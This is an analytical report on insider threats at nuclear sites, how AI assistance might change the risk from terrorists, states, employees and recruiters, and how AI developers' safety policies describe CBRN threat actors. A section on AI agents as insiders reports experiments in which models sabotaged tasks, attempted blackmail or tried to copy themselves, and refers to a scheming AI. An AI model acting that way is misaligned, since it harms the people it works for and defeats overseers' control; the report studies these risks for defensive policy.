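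Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other organisations. Several are about managers who trust their staff too readily. An organisation that thinks of its employees as a carefully screened elite may assume that only other organisations have disloyal staff. Background checks strengthen this belief, although an employee can change long after passing one. Guards also need supervision, since they committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts recorded in one database at guarded non-nuclear sites.

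An insider's colleagues often see warning signs and do nothing. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, carrying supplies and doing maintenance outside their most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and spoke of a coming holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it, though the rules required them to report suspicious behaviour. In 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. There is no suggestion that he harmed any of the plants.

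### The theft at Luch

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Luch, a Russian research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first case of trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for proliferation. Smirnov had worked at Luch for more than 25 years. According to the US broadcaster PBS, Russia's runaway inflation had left him short of money, and he had read a newspaper article about the supposed street value of uranium.

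Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that he had no particular buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. The police caught him by accident and were not looking for uranium. PBS reports that they arrested him at a railway station with friends whom they suspected of an unrelated crime, while Atomic Archive says they suspected him of stealing equipment. A court gave him three years' probation.

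CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* notes that the insider's colleagues never questioned letting him work alone with the nuclear material. He seemed safe because he had worked there for so long, and a background check when he joined could not have predicted that inflation would erode his salary decades later. Money trouble would not have singled him out either, because most Russian nuclear workers had it at the time.

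The stolen uranium contained about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, well under the 5-kilogram threshold for Category I. Lackner and Kara's study covered only Category I theft, so it would leave out one of the best-documented nuclear thefts.

### The damage at Doel

On 5 August 2014 somebody deliberately damaged the steam turbine of Doel 4, a reactor in northern Belgium owned by Electrabel. The plant shut down automatically. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably done it. In Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014), a company spokesman said that no outsiders had got into the plant but would not say whether an employee was responsible.

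Nobody has established who sabotaged Doel 4 or why. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* quotes an official who believed that the culprit had prepared for a long time and that investigators were concentrating on terrorism. More than five years later, police were still asking the public to help identify a suspect, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. The same paper's *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the magistrate eventually closed the inquiry without charging anyone. The case for an insider is strong, but it rests on the absence of any sign of an intruder.

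Doel may not count as sabotage in the sense of an act meant to release radiation, since the damage was to the turbine and nobody knows what the person intended. Bunn and Sagan think many earlier incidents were meant to send a message, not to spread radioactivity. The Doel reactor stayed out of service until 19 December, and estimates of the repair bill range from €30 million (VRT NWS) to more than €100 million (The Brussels Times). Electrabel's *Doel 4* also describes psychological and social effects on employees, who had to keep working without knowing whether one of them was responsible.

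### How far the known cases represent the rest

Known cases are a poor sample of all cases. The police found Smirnov's uranium by chance, so other thieves may have escaped notice. Thieves who have to look for a buyer are also more likely to be caught than those who keep the material or already have a buyer. Many of the documented thefts took place in Russia in the early 1990s, when nuclear workers were unusually poor and controls unusually weak.

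Secrecy limits the evidence further. Nuclear operators routinely share accident reports so that others can learn from them, but Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security incidents. Operators have reason to fear embarrassment, and so few nuclear cases are public that researchers have turned to casinos and drug manufacturers for lessons. Accounts of the best-known cases also conflict. They differ on Smirnov's arrest and even on the year of his theft, which PBS gives as 1993.

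The finding that insiders were involved in all nuclear thefts with known circumstances is a good reason for operators to guard against their own staff. It does not mean that any particular employee is likely to steal, and the chance of that must be very small given how many people have worked at nuclear sites.

### What AI changes for an insider

An AI model affects the three advantages in different ways. It cannot give an employee a pass to a locked room. An experienced employee will also learn little from it about their own part of the site, because they already know most of what is in the public documents that would help an outsider.

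An AI model could help an insider more with matters outside their own job than with matters within it. The IAEA advises operators to limit what each insider knows as well as where they can go. A model that explains unfamiliar systems or draws conclusions from scattered public documents could weaken the limit on knowledge, but not the limit on access. The gain would be largest for someone with wide access and narrow training, such as a contractor who visits many parts of a plant but understands only one kind of equipment.

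An insider who puts questions to a chatbot rather than a colleague also gives colleagues one less chance to notice worrying behaviour. In a study of computer sabotage at critical infrastructure, cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97 per cent of the insiders had drawn the attention of supervisors or colleagues through such behaviour before they acted. The company that runs the chatbot may notice the questions, unless the insider uses an open-weight model on a private computer.

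Better information could sometimes deter an insider. Smirnov knew his workplace well but misjudged the market, and an honest answer about his chances of finding a buyer might have put him off.

AI may have a larger effect on unwitting staff. Lackner and Kara list convincing, personally tailored phishing messages and falsified data among the ways a model could help an attacker mislead a site's employees. An outsider could also use AI to imitate a manager's voice and appear to have authority. Vetting offers little protection against these tactics, because a deceived employee is loyal and has nothing to hide. A US security expert quoted by Bunn and Sagan thinks careless and complacent insiders are a bigger threat than malicious ones, partly because they unintentionally help outsiders. If that is right, a developer that tests only how its model helps a malicious employee overlooks the bigger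 threat. But people fell for fraudulent messages long before chatbots existed, and nobody in the workshops measured how much more often attackers using AI would deceive nuclear staff.

AI is also likely to change how insiders are recruited. Outside groups do take an interest in individual nuclear employees. DW reports that in 2015 investigators found that a terrorism suspect's flat contained surveillance footage of a Belgian nuclear official, although the footage does not prove a plan to recruit or coerce the official. A model could help a recruiter choose whom to approach, write the first message and keep up a friendly correspondence for months. It might be most useful for finding passive insiders, since a person who would never steal anything may be willing to answer a few questions.

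However, a recruiter who contacts a thousand employees to find one willing helper gives the other 999 a chance to report the approach. Staff may not report what they hear, as Mobley's case shows, so this protection depends on whether a site makes reporting easy and takes reports seriously. Lackner and Kara recommend training staff to expect approaches by AI chatbots.

### AI used to detect insiders

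Operators can also use AI to look for signs of an insider threat, such as unusual computer use or a change in someone's behaviour. Such software could combine small warning signs that different supervisors have noticed. Lackner and Kara suggest using AI to detect phishing messages but give no error rates.

Insider adversaries are so rare that even a low error rate can make most alerts false. Suppose a site has 5,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft, and that software correctly flags 90 per cent of real threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other employees. These figures are invented and optimistic about the software's accuracy. The software would still flag about 50 innocent people, and probably the guilty one. In a year when no employee was planning anything, every flag would be false.

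The study of computer saboteurs has a similar limitation. It found that 97 per cent of them had shown worrying behaviour, but a site's managers also need to know how many harmless employees behave the same way. The study found that 92 per cent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, although most people who have a dispute with their employer do not sabotage anything.

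Too many false alarms can make a site less secure. In 2012 three protesters set off several alarms at a US nuclear weapons plant, and guards did not check them for some time. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of responding. Staff who review warnings from an AI system that watches employees could lose patience too, although the plant's system was not of that kind.

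Closer monitoring also reduces employees' privacy, and a false accusation could end a career. Monitoring might even make insider attacks more likely by causing resentment, as Bunn and Sagan regard disgruntlement as a major cause of such attacks in other industries. They recommend treating staff fairly and handling complaints well, which they say is neither difficult nor expensive. Monitoring must also cover the people who run it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

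### Collusion

The IAEA defines collusion as cooperation between an insider adversary and another insider or an outsider for an illegal or malicious purpose. In one such case in 1982, Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, set off explosives there on behalf of the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. The plant had not yet begun operating.

In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most nuclear security experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of non-nuclear cases. In 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

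Outsiders can also coerce insiders into helping them. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The bank required two managers to act together, which protects against one dishonest manager but not against an outsider who threatens both.

Collusion defeats separate estimates because each partner supplies what the other lacks. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

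| Actor | Chance of gaining access | Chance of completing the rest | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside group alone | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Employee alone | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Both together | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The partnership first has to form without anyone reporting it. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the overall chance is 4.5 per cent, still more than the chances for the group alone and the employee alone combined. If AI made recruitment more effective and doubled that 10 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 9 per cent. The estimates for the group alone and the employee alone would not change, so a developer that tested each of them separately would find no uplift.

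Testing every possible combination of colluding insiders is impractical, because a site with 50 distinct roles has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. The IAEA acknowledges this difficulty and suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion harder, such as dividing up information and observing staff.

### Employees of AI developers

Some employees of AI companies can use models that the public cannot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters and which developers use for testing. Companies also use new models before releasing them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

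The guide advises developers to assess such employees by means, motive and opportunity. Means include the person's skills and whatever the internal model adds to them. Vetting and records of security violations provide evidence about motive, while access controls and monitoring provide evidence about opportunity. The guide also recommends that companies tell regulators, in confidence, how many people can use versions of the model with reduced filters, and that they test their security against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. According to the guide, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its security standard did not yet cover sophisticated insiders.

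Insiders at nuclear sites and at AI companies both have authorised access, may act from any motive and can work with outsiders. They differ mainly in what they can reach. A nuclear employee may be able to reach the material or the plant itself, whereas an AI company's employee can reach only a tool. Someone who uses an unfiltered model to plan a nuclear theft still has to get into the site.

A nuclear operator can count its material and sometimes recover what is stolen, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, and the developer cannot get every copy back. The added risk from a stolen or unfiltered model depends on how much more capable it is than the open-weight models that anyone can already run without safeguards.

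The IAEA's definition of an insider includes people with authorised access to sensitive nuclear information. If nuclear specialists share such information with AI developers to improve their tests, as Lackner and Kara recommend, the employees who receive it become nuclear insiders under this definition.

### AI agents as insiders

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose treating some AI models as insiders. A misaligned model has goals, and therefore actions, that differ from what its developers or users intended. They write about the US government, which now uses AI models on classified networks, and do not discuss nuclear sites.

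Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models can fit the definition of an insider, which is someone or something with authorised access that causes damage, intentionally or not. Models increasingly have such access, and in experiments some have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff, while most existing rules cover only people. They recommend testing models in realistic conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they can do if both measures fail. They concede that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to real use, though they cite occasional anomalies outside tests.

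The analogy between an AI agent and a human insider works well for access. The IAEA counts authorised computer access as insider access, so an operator could restrict an agent's permissions much as it restricts an employee's. It could also require a person to approve important actions.

"Functionally indistinguishable" overstates the similarity between AI models and human insiders. The IAEA expects many human insiders to stop if they are likely to be identified, and there is no comparable reason to expect this of a model. Background checks and fair treatment at work also have no obvious equivalent for models. But an operator can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which it cannot do with a job applicant. Copies of one model may also share the same fault, so a rule that two people must approve an action loses much of its value if both approvers are copies of the same model.

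An AI agent that an outsider has tricked resembles an unwitting insider, who has authorised access but does not know whom they are helping. Because a person is misusing the agent, this case is closer to the report's subject than that of a misaligned agent, which is not itself a threat actor. The 2025 workshops did not cover tricked agents.

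## How AI assistance changes each actor's chance of success

A state would use an AI model mainly to save time or stay hidden, a terrorist group would use it to plan, and a recruiter would use it to find a willing employee. A simple calculation of the expected harm that each kind of help adds makes it possible to compare them.

### The risk sum

The expected harm from deliberate nuclear misuse in one year is

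R = Σ n × q × p × H

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every type of actor. For each type, n is the number of actors, q is the chance that one of them makes an attempt that year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm if it does. AI's contribution is the sum with the model minus the sum without it:

ΔR = R(with the model) − R(without the model)

Suppose there are 20 terrorist groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack in a given year. Each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 20 deaths a year, which corresponds to one successful attack in about 5,000 years. If an AI model doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, the expected harm rises to 40 deaths a year, of which the model contributes 20.

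In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, use nearly the same factors, but count the attempts each actor makes in a year. They first estimate the risk without AI from historical rates and incident reports. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete a particular test task. The method separates the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI could attract new attackers as well as let existing ones work faster.

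Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyber-attack. They estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them, and that all four factors contributed. They used a panel of human experts for only one scenario and relied largely on language models simulating experts for the rest. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but the result is still a reason to consider more than the chance of success in a nuclear estimate.

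Some assessments ignore AI's effect on the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift, as above, as the difference in yearly risk with and without an AI assistant, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts. If AI doubled both q and p in the example of the 20 groups, expected deaths would rise from 20 a year to 80, an increase of 60. An estimate that assumed fixed attempts would put the increase at 20.

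AI assistance will probably change q. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of catastrophic terrorism, although physical barriers remain. It doesn't estimate the size of these increases, and it assumes that terrorists get access to sufficiently capable models. AI could also lower q if an honest answer discouraged a group from trying.

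Adding up the harms requires a common unit. SaferAI's cyber estimates use dollars, but nuclear outcomes are harder to compare. Stolen material causes no deaths until someone uses it, and scholars disagree about whether another nuclear-armed state makes war more or less likely. Calculating R separately for each outcome is therefore safer. A theft and a later explosion using the stolen material should count as one path, so that the same deaths aren't counted twice.

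### A terrorist group without material

The numbers in this example and the next two are inventions for illustration. A group wants to build and set off an improvised nuclear device. It has a 0.5 chance of planning adequately, a 0.01 chance of obtaining weapon-usable material and a 0.2 chance of completing the remaining steps:

p = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001

| Change | Calculation | Chance of success | Compared with the start |
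|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Perfect planning | 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.002 | 2 times |
| Double the access to material | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.002 | 2 times |
| Perfect planning and perfect remaining steps | 1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 | 10 times |
| Certain access to material | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 times |

The difficulty of getting material limits how much AI help with planning or construction can raise a group's chance of success, but the common argument that such help therefore hardly matters is only partly right. As long as the group has a 1 per cent chance of getting material, no help with anything else can raise its overall chance above 1 per cent. Within that limit, perfect planning and construction would still make success ten times as likely, and for the 20 groups above they would raise the expected harm from 20 deaths a year to 200.

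The chances of success at each step multiply, so doubling the chance of any one step doubles the chance of the whole. The word "bottleneck" causes some of the confusion about this, because in a factory the slowest machine sets the output and speeding up the others adds nothing. Similarly, the slowest task sets the length of a state programme when its tasks run in parallel.

The bottleneck has the most room to improve. If planning already works half the time, its chance of success can only double, while a 1 per cent chance of access could in principle rise a hundredfold. A gain of one percentage point also has more effect at the bottleneck. Raising access from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the overall chance of success, while raising planning from 50 to 51 per cent increases it by only a fiftieth. A little AI help with access could therefore raise the overall chance more than a great deal of help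 with planning.

Sites would exactly cancel the effect of perfect planning if they halved the group's chance of obtaining material, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

### A state trying to stay hidden

A proliferator can make its own material, but it has to finish before others discover its programme and stop it. If others discover such programmes at a constant rate of d a year, the chance of staying hidden for T years is

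S = e^(−d × T)

With a detection rate of 0.2 a year, a programme that takes eight years has about a 0.20 chance of staying hidden until it finishes. If AI shortens the programme to six years, the chance rises to about 0.30. But if the detection rate also rises to 0.3 a year, the chance falls to about 0.17, lower than before the proliferator had AI.

A state's chance of success depends only on d multiplied by T, so cutting the detection rate by a quarter helps as much as cutting the programme's length by a quarter. A state that did both would have a chance of about 0.41. But a faster programme might need more staff and make more purchases each year, which would make it easier to notice. The six-year programme loses its advantage if the detection rate rises above about 0.27.

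Better odds could also lead more states to try, as in the opportunism scenarios of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, which link attempts to the Relative Advantage Index. If the shorter programme led to 50% more attempts, the expected number of programmes that stay hidden would be about 2.2 times the original, rather than 1.5 times.

The chance of staying hidden differs from the chance of success, because a programme can fail in secret or succeed after being exposed, as North Korea's did. Suppose a hidden programme has an 80 per cent chance of producing a weapon and an exposed one has a 30 per cent chance. The shorter programme then raises the overall chance of a weapon from about 40 to 45 per cent, an increase of about an eighth, although it raises the chance of staying hidden by half.

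### An insider and a recruiter

An employee of a nuclear site already has access, so AI's effect depends on whether it helps the employee carry out a theft or helps outsiders recruit the employee. Suppose outsiders recruit an average of 0.02 employees a year, or one every 50 years, and each recruitment has a 0.25 chance of leading to a theft. The expected number of thefts is then 0.005 a year.

If the employee uses a model to learn about unfamiliar systems and this raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 0.25 to 0.275, the expected number becomes 0.0055. If using a model instead doubles the recruitment rate, the expected number becomes 0.01. Learning about the systems would have the same effect only if it raised the chance of success to 0.5.

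However, a recruiter cannot double the recruitment rate just by sending twice as many messages. Suppose each employee who receives a message has a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing and a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and that the first report ends the campaign. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Sending messages faster ends the campaign sooner but doesn't change the recruiter's chance of success. To raise it, AI would have to make each message more persuasive or choose better targets. The chance would rise to about 3.8 per cent if twice as many people agreed, or if half as many reported the approach. A recruiter who can start again under a new false identity after each report is harder to stop, because sending more messages then raises the chance of success.

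AI safety assessments can easily overlook ways AI could help human insiders. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a sample safety argument about a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, with British government guidance on human insiders. The safety argument omitted the possibility that AI might influence malicious employees, teach them new skills or help an outsider gain access. The comparison identifies possible routes to harm but does not measure their likelihood.

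### Assumptions that can fail

As with Mueller's barriers, the chance of success at each step has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in a trial at Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. People without specialist training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, using either an AI model or an ordinary search engine. Expert reviewers scored each step as if all the earlier ones had worked.

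This rule can fail for averages across different groups. Suppose one group in ten is strong and has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining material, while the others have no chance, so the average is still 1 per cent. If the strong groups also have a 90 per cent chance of planning well and a 60 per cent chance of completing the remaining steps, the average chance of success is 0.0054. Multiplying the averages from the terrorist example gives 0.001, less than a fifth of that.

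The same correlation makes AI help with planning less important. Perfect planning would raise the average chance of success only from 0.0054 to 0.006, because the groups that most need the help cannot get material. Analysts who ignore differences between groups may therefore underestimate the existing danger and overestimate what AI adds to it. Murray and colleagues include shared causes in their model, so an attacker's skill, for example, can affect several steps at once.

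The sum also assumes that attackers and defenders do not react to each other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces the path from an AI capability to harm without assigning probabilities. It classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as linear, which excludes feedback between the steps, and its worked example is a biological attack. A linear model is reasonable for a single terrorist plot but suits a state programme less well, because inspectors change their methods after a discovery and one state's programme may lead a rival to start its own.

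Attackers can also change targets. Suppose a group that picks a site at random has a 1 per cent chance of stealing material, but would have a 3 per cent chance at the weakest site. AI that only helped the group find the weakest site would triple its chance of success. The overall security of a country's sites can therefore depend heavily on the weakest of them.

AI might also lead an attacker to abandon a nuclear plan. If it makes conventional attacks easier, a group that prefers simple methods has even less reason to attempt a nuclear one, and q falls. A model built from a fixed list of scenarios would miss such changes. Murray and colleagues choose their scenarios partly by how common they have been, and acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new combinations of attacker, target and method.

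One general-purpose model may help with several steps at once. If it made each of the three steps in the terrorist example 50 per cent more likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise by a factor of about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). A developer that tested the steps separately would find three modest gains and could easily conclude that none was alarming. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and count one cause several times. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns that the spread of AI capabilities appears in several of its routes to catastrophe, so treating the routes as independent could exaggerate the total risk.

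The hardest problem is that the chance of a successful attack is too small to measure. Under the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 23,000 attempts in each group to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but only about 55 in each group to detect a rise in the chance of adequate planning from 50 to 75 per cent. Testers can therefore estimate how much a model improves one step without knowing the chance that the whole attack succeeds, although a better written plan may not raise the real chance of success by the same proportion.

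Expert judgement is a poor substitute for data here. In the Amazon trial, technical reviewers gave the model-assisted nuclear plans an average 8 per cent chance of delivering the material, while reviewers with security experience gave them 14 per cent. Technical reviewers gave the biological plans an average 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, while those with security experience gave them 19.6 per cent. Even the 17 per cent threshold that Gupta and colleagues use for nuclear smuggling is based on only 23 known cases.

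Experts judge probabilities better where they have seen many attacks. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cyber security expert, the expert objected to all three. They tested only one person, but the result suggests that experts can use experience to spot bad estimates. Nobody has comparable experience of nuclear terrorism. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare events cause most of the harm. Their advice to model such events separately would apply to nuclear attacks.

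These problems make the sum unsuitable as a single estimate of AI-enabled nuclear risk. It is more useful for finding which factor matters most for each actor and showing how the answer changes under different assumptions.

### Bottlenecks and evidence for each actor

Interference with a rival's command systems needs a different definition of success from the other outcomes. An attacker may want only to confuse the rival, so p has to be the chance that the interference leads to nuclear use, intended or not. The Arms Control Association and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both argue that AI could also raise the risk of nuclear use without any interference, by revealing where a rival's weapons are.

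The evidence on radiological attacks is somewhat stronger. In a study where nobody carried out the plans, Gupta and colleagues found that the model meaningfully improved radiological planning but not planning in the nuclear scenario, which covered acquiring and smuggling material but not building a device.

In the table, "moderate" confidence means that past cases or an experiment support the judgement, and "low" confidence means that it rests mainly on argument, simulation or expert opinion. No judgement about AI's contribution warrants high confidence.

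| Actor | Outcome | Bottleneck | AI's most plausible contribution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferator | First nuclear weapon | Producing fissile material before others stop the programme | Saving specialists' time and hiding the work | Moderate about the bottleneck, low about AI's effect |
| Nuclear-armed state | More advanced warheads | Confidence in a design without explosive tests | Better simulation with purpose-built models | Low, because the work is secret |
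| Nuclear-armed state | Interference with a rival's command or warning systems | Lasting covert access to secure networks | Deceiving the people who rely on the systems | Low |
| Terrorist group | Theft of material, or sabotage | Getting past a site's defences | Choosing a target and planning | Low; one trial found no material uplift for smuggling |
| Terrorist group | Improvised nuclear device | Obtaining weapon-usable material | Practical advice once the group has material | Moderate about the bottleneck, low about AI's effect |
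| Terrorist group or lone attacker | Dirty bomb | Handling the source safely and causing serious harm | Technical advice | Moderate that AI can improve a novice's plan, low about real attacks |
| Employee acting alone | Theft of material | Removing it unnoticed | Explaining matters outside the employee's job | Low |
| Employee acting alone | Sabotage | Knowledge of unfamiliar systems | Explaining how those systems work | Low |
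| Employee with an outside partner | Theft or sabotage | Forming the partnership before anyone reports it | Finding, persuading or deceiving employees | Low; nobody has measured this at nuclear sites |

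## Which actors AI developers' safety policies cover

An AI developer's safety policy is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer has to decide whose misuse the policy should cover.

Many of these policies go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The terms, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), let a company base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep the promise without describing an attacker. Four more companies have since joined, and twelve have published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*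 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### The twelve policies

Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table summarises those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI also draw on documents from later in 2026.

| Developer | Date of policy | Actors described for CBRN misuse |
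|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | People who are not subject experts |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds; a well-resourced team |
| G42 | February 2025 | A person with introductory biology experience; "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Magic | July 2024 | Non-experts and experts |
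| Meta | April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; highly skilled actors; groups with extensive resources |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | People with a scientific or technical education; experts educated to PhD level |
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | August 2024 to December 2025 | None |

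Seven of the twelve developers describe someone with little skill or few resources, and five describe experts. Only Anthropic and Meta describe a well-resourced group. No developer names a state as a recipient of CBRN help, although Google DeepMind mentions "well-resourced state actors" when discussing cyber-attacks. None describes an employee of a nuclear site.

Developers wrote most of the descriptions with chemical and biological weapons in mind, and Zhang finds less about radiological and nuclear actors. Many descriptions are also too vague to guide testing. Zhang asks what makes someone an expert, what "well-resourced" means and how medium skill differs from low skill. Even whether testers give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker has. Magic gives one of the most precise descriptions, but it is of a cyber-attacker, a talented computer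 science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions of this kind, though they arguably need them most because they cannot recall a released model.

### Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta

Amazon's policy covers all four types of weapon but only one type of actor, the non-expert. Gupta and colleagues based the entry rules for Amazon's trial on this. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have a degree in it. Participants in the nuclear part needed no scientific background and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

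The novice Amazon describes for nuclear risk may know less science than the one it describes for chemical risk, although nuclear weapons work demands more industry and organisation. Finding that a model did not help such a novice would be little evidence of how much it could help a trained engineer. Gupta and colleagues read developers' policies as largely requiring uplift studies to use non-experts. That is reasonable for the lowest thresholds, but a study of non-experts cannot show whether a model has reached the thresholds that five developers have written for experts.

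Google DeepMind also considers which actors its policy covers when assessing how well to protect its models from theft. In the September 2025 version of the policy that Zhang quotes, it argues that the actors likely to gain the most CBRN help have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at RAND's OC3 level, which includes criminal hacking groups.

If that is right, protecting a model against more capable thieves would do little to reduce CBRN risk. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because a state that wants them but lacks particular specialists could benefit from an unrestricted model and may have an intelligence service able to steal one.

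The April 2026 version of Meta's safety policy covers the widest range of actors, from small cells to groups with extensive resources. Zhang also quotes a commitment to consider actors' money and their access to computing, laboratories and restricted materials. This approach suits nuclear risk better than rating skill alone, since a terrorist group's main obstacle is getting nuclear material. But "extensive resources" could describe a rich sect or a government, and the two would need quite different help from AI.

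### Anthropic

Anthropic once had a threshold aimed at states. Added in March 2025, it covered AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons (Anthropic, 2026, version history). That description comes close to the proliferators for whom expert help seems most plausible, those with working institutions but too few specialists.

The threshold soon became hard to apply. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help such programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The sentence Zhang quotes makes the more cautious claim that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Both statements concern CBRN weapons as a group, so neither is evidence that the model could help with a nuclear programme in particular.

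Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. The first covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known types of weapon. The second covers AI that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a "well-resourced team" would otherwise need to develop a new type.

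This wording replaced "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", the phrase in the April version that Zhang surveyed. Anthropic now gives an example of such a team, a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. That answers Zhang's question about what "well-resourced" means, but such a programme is much smaller than a state nuclear programme.

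Anthropic's policy covers states and insiders under a different threshold, for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The fields Anthropic lists include energy and weapons development, so the threshold could in principle cover nuclear weapons research. Anthropic thinks a developer at that level should make a strong case that its models would not significantly help users cause a catastrophe, even if those users are backed by "top-tier states" or are its own employees with the highest access.

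In practice this currently covers little nuclear risk, because Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. The demands about states and insiders are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers nuclear and radiological threats as well as chemical and biological ones. The actors listed in Zhang's quotation from the March 2026 version are people with basic technical backgrounds and moderately resourced teams with expert support, not states. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* also describes a classifier that the company developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect nuclear misuse.

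### OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risk and moved it to a new group of "Research Categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself.

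The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Nuclear harm is plainly severe, so it presumably fell short on one or more of the others.

OpenAI gave fuller reasons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Making a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of information and expertise, some of it classified. It also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It promised further research and discussions with national security specialists.

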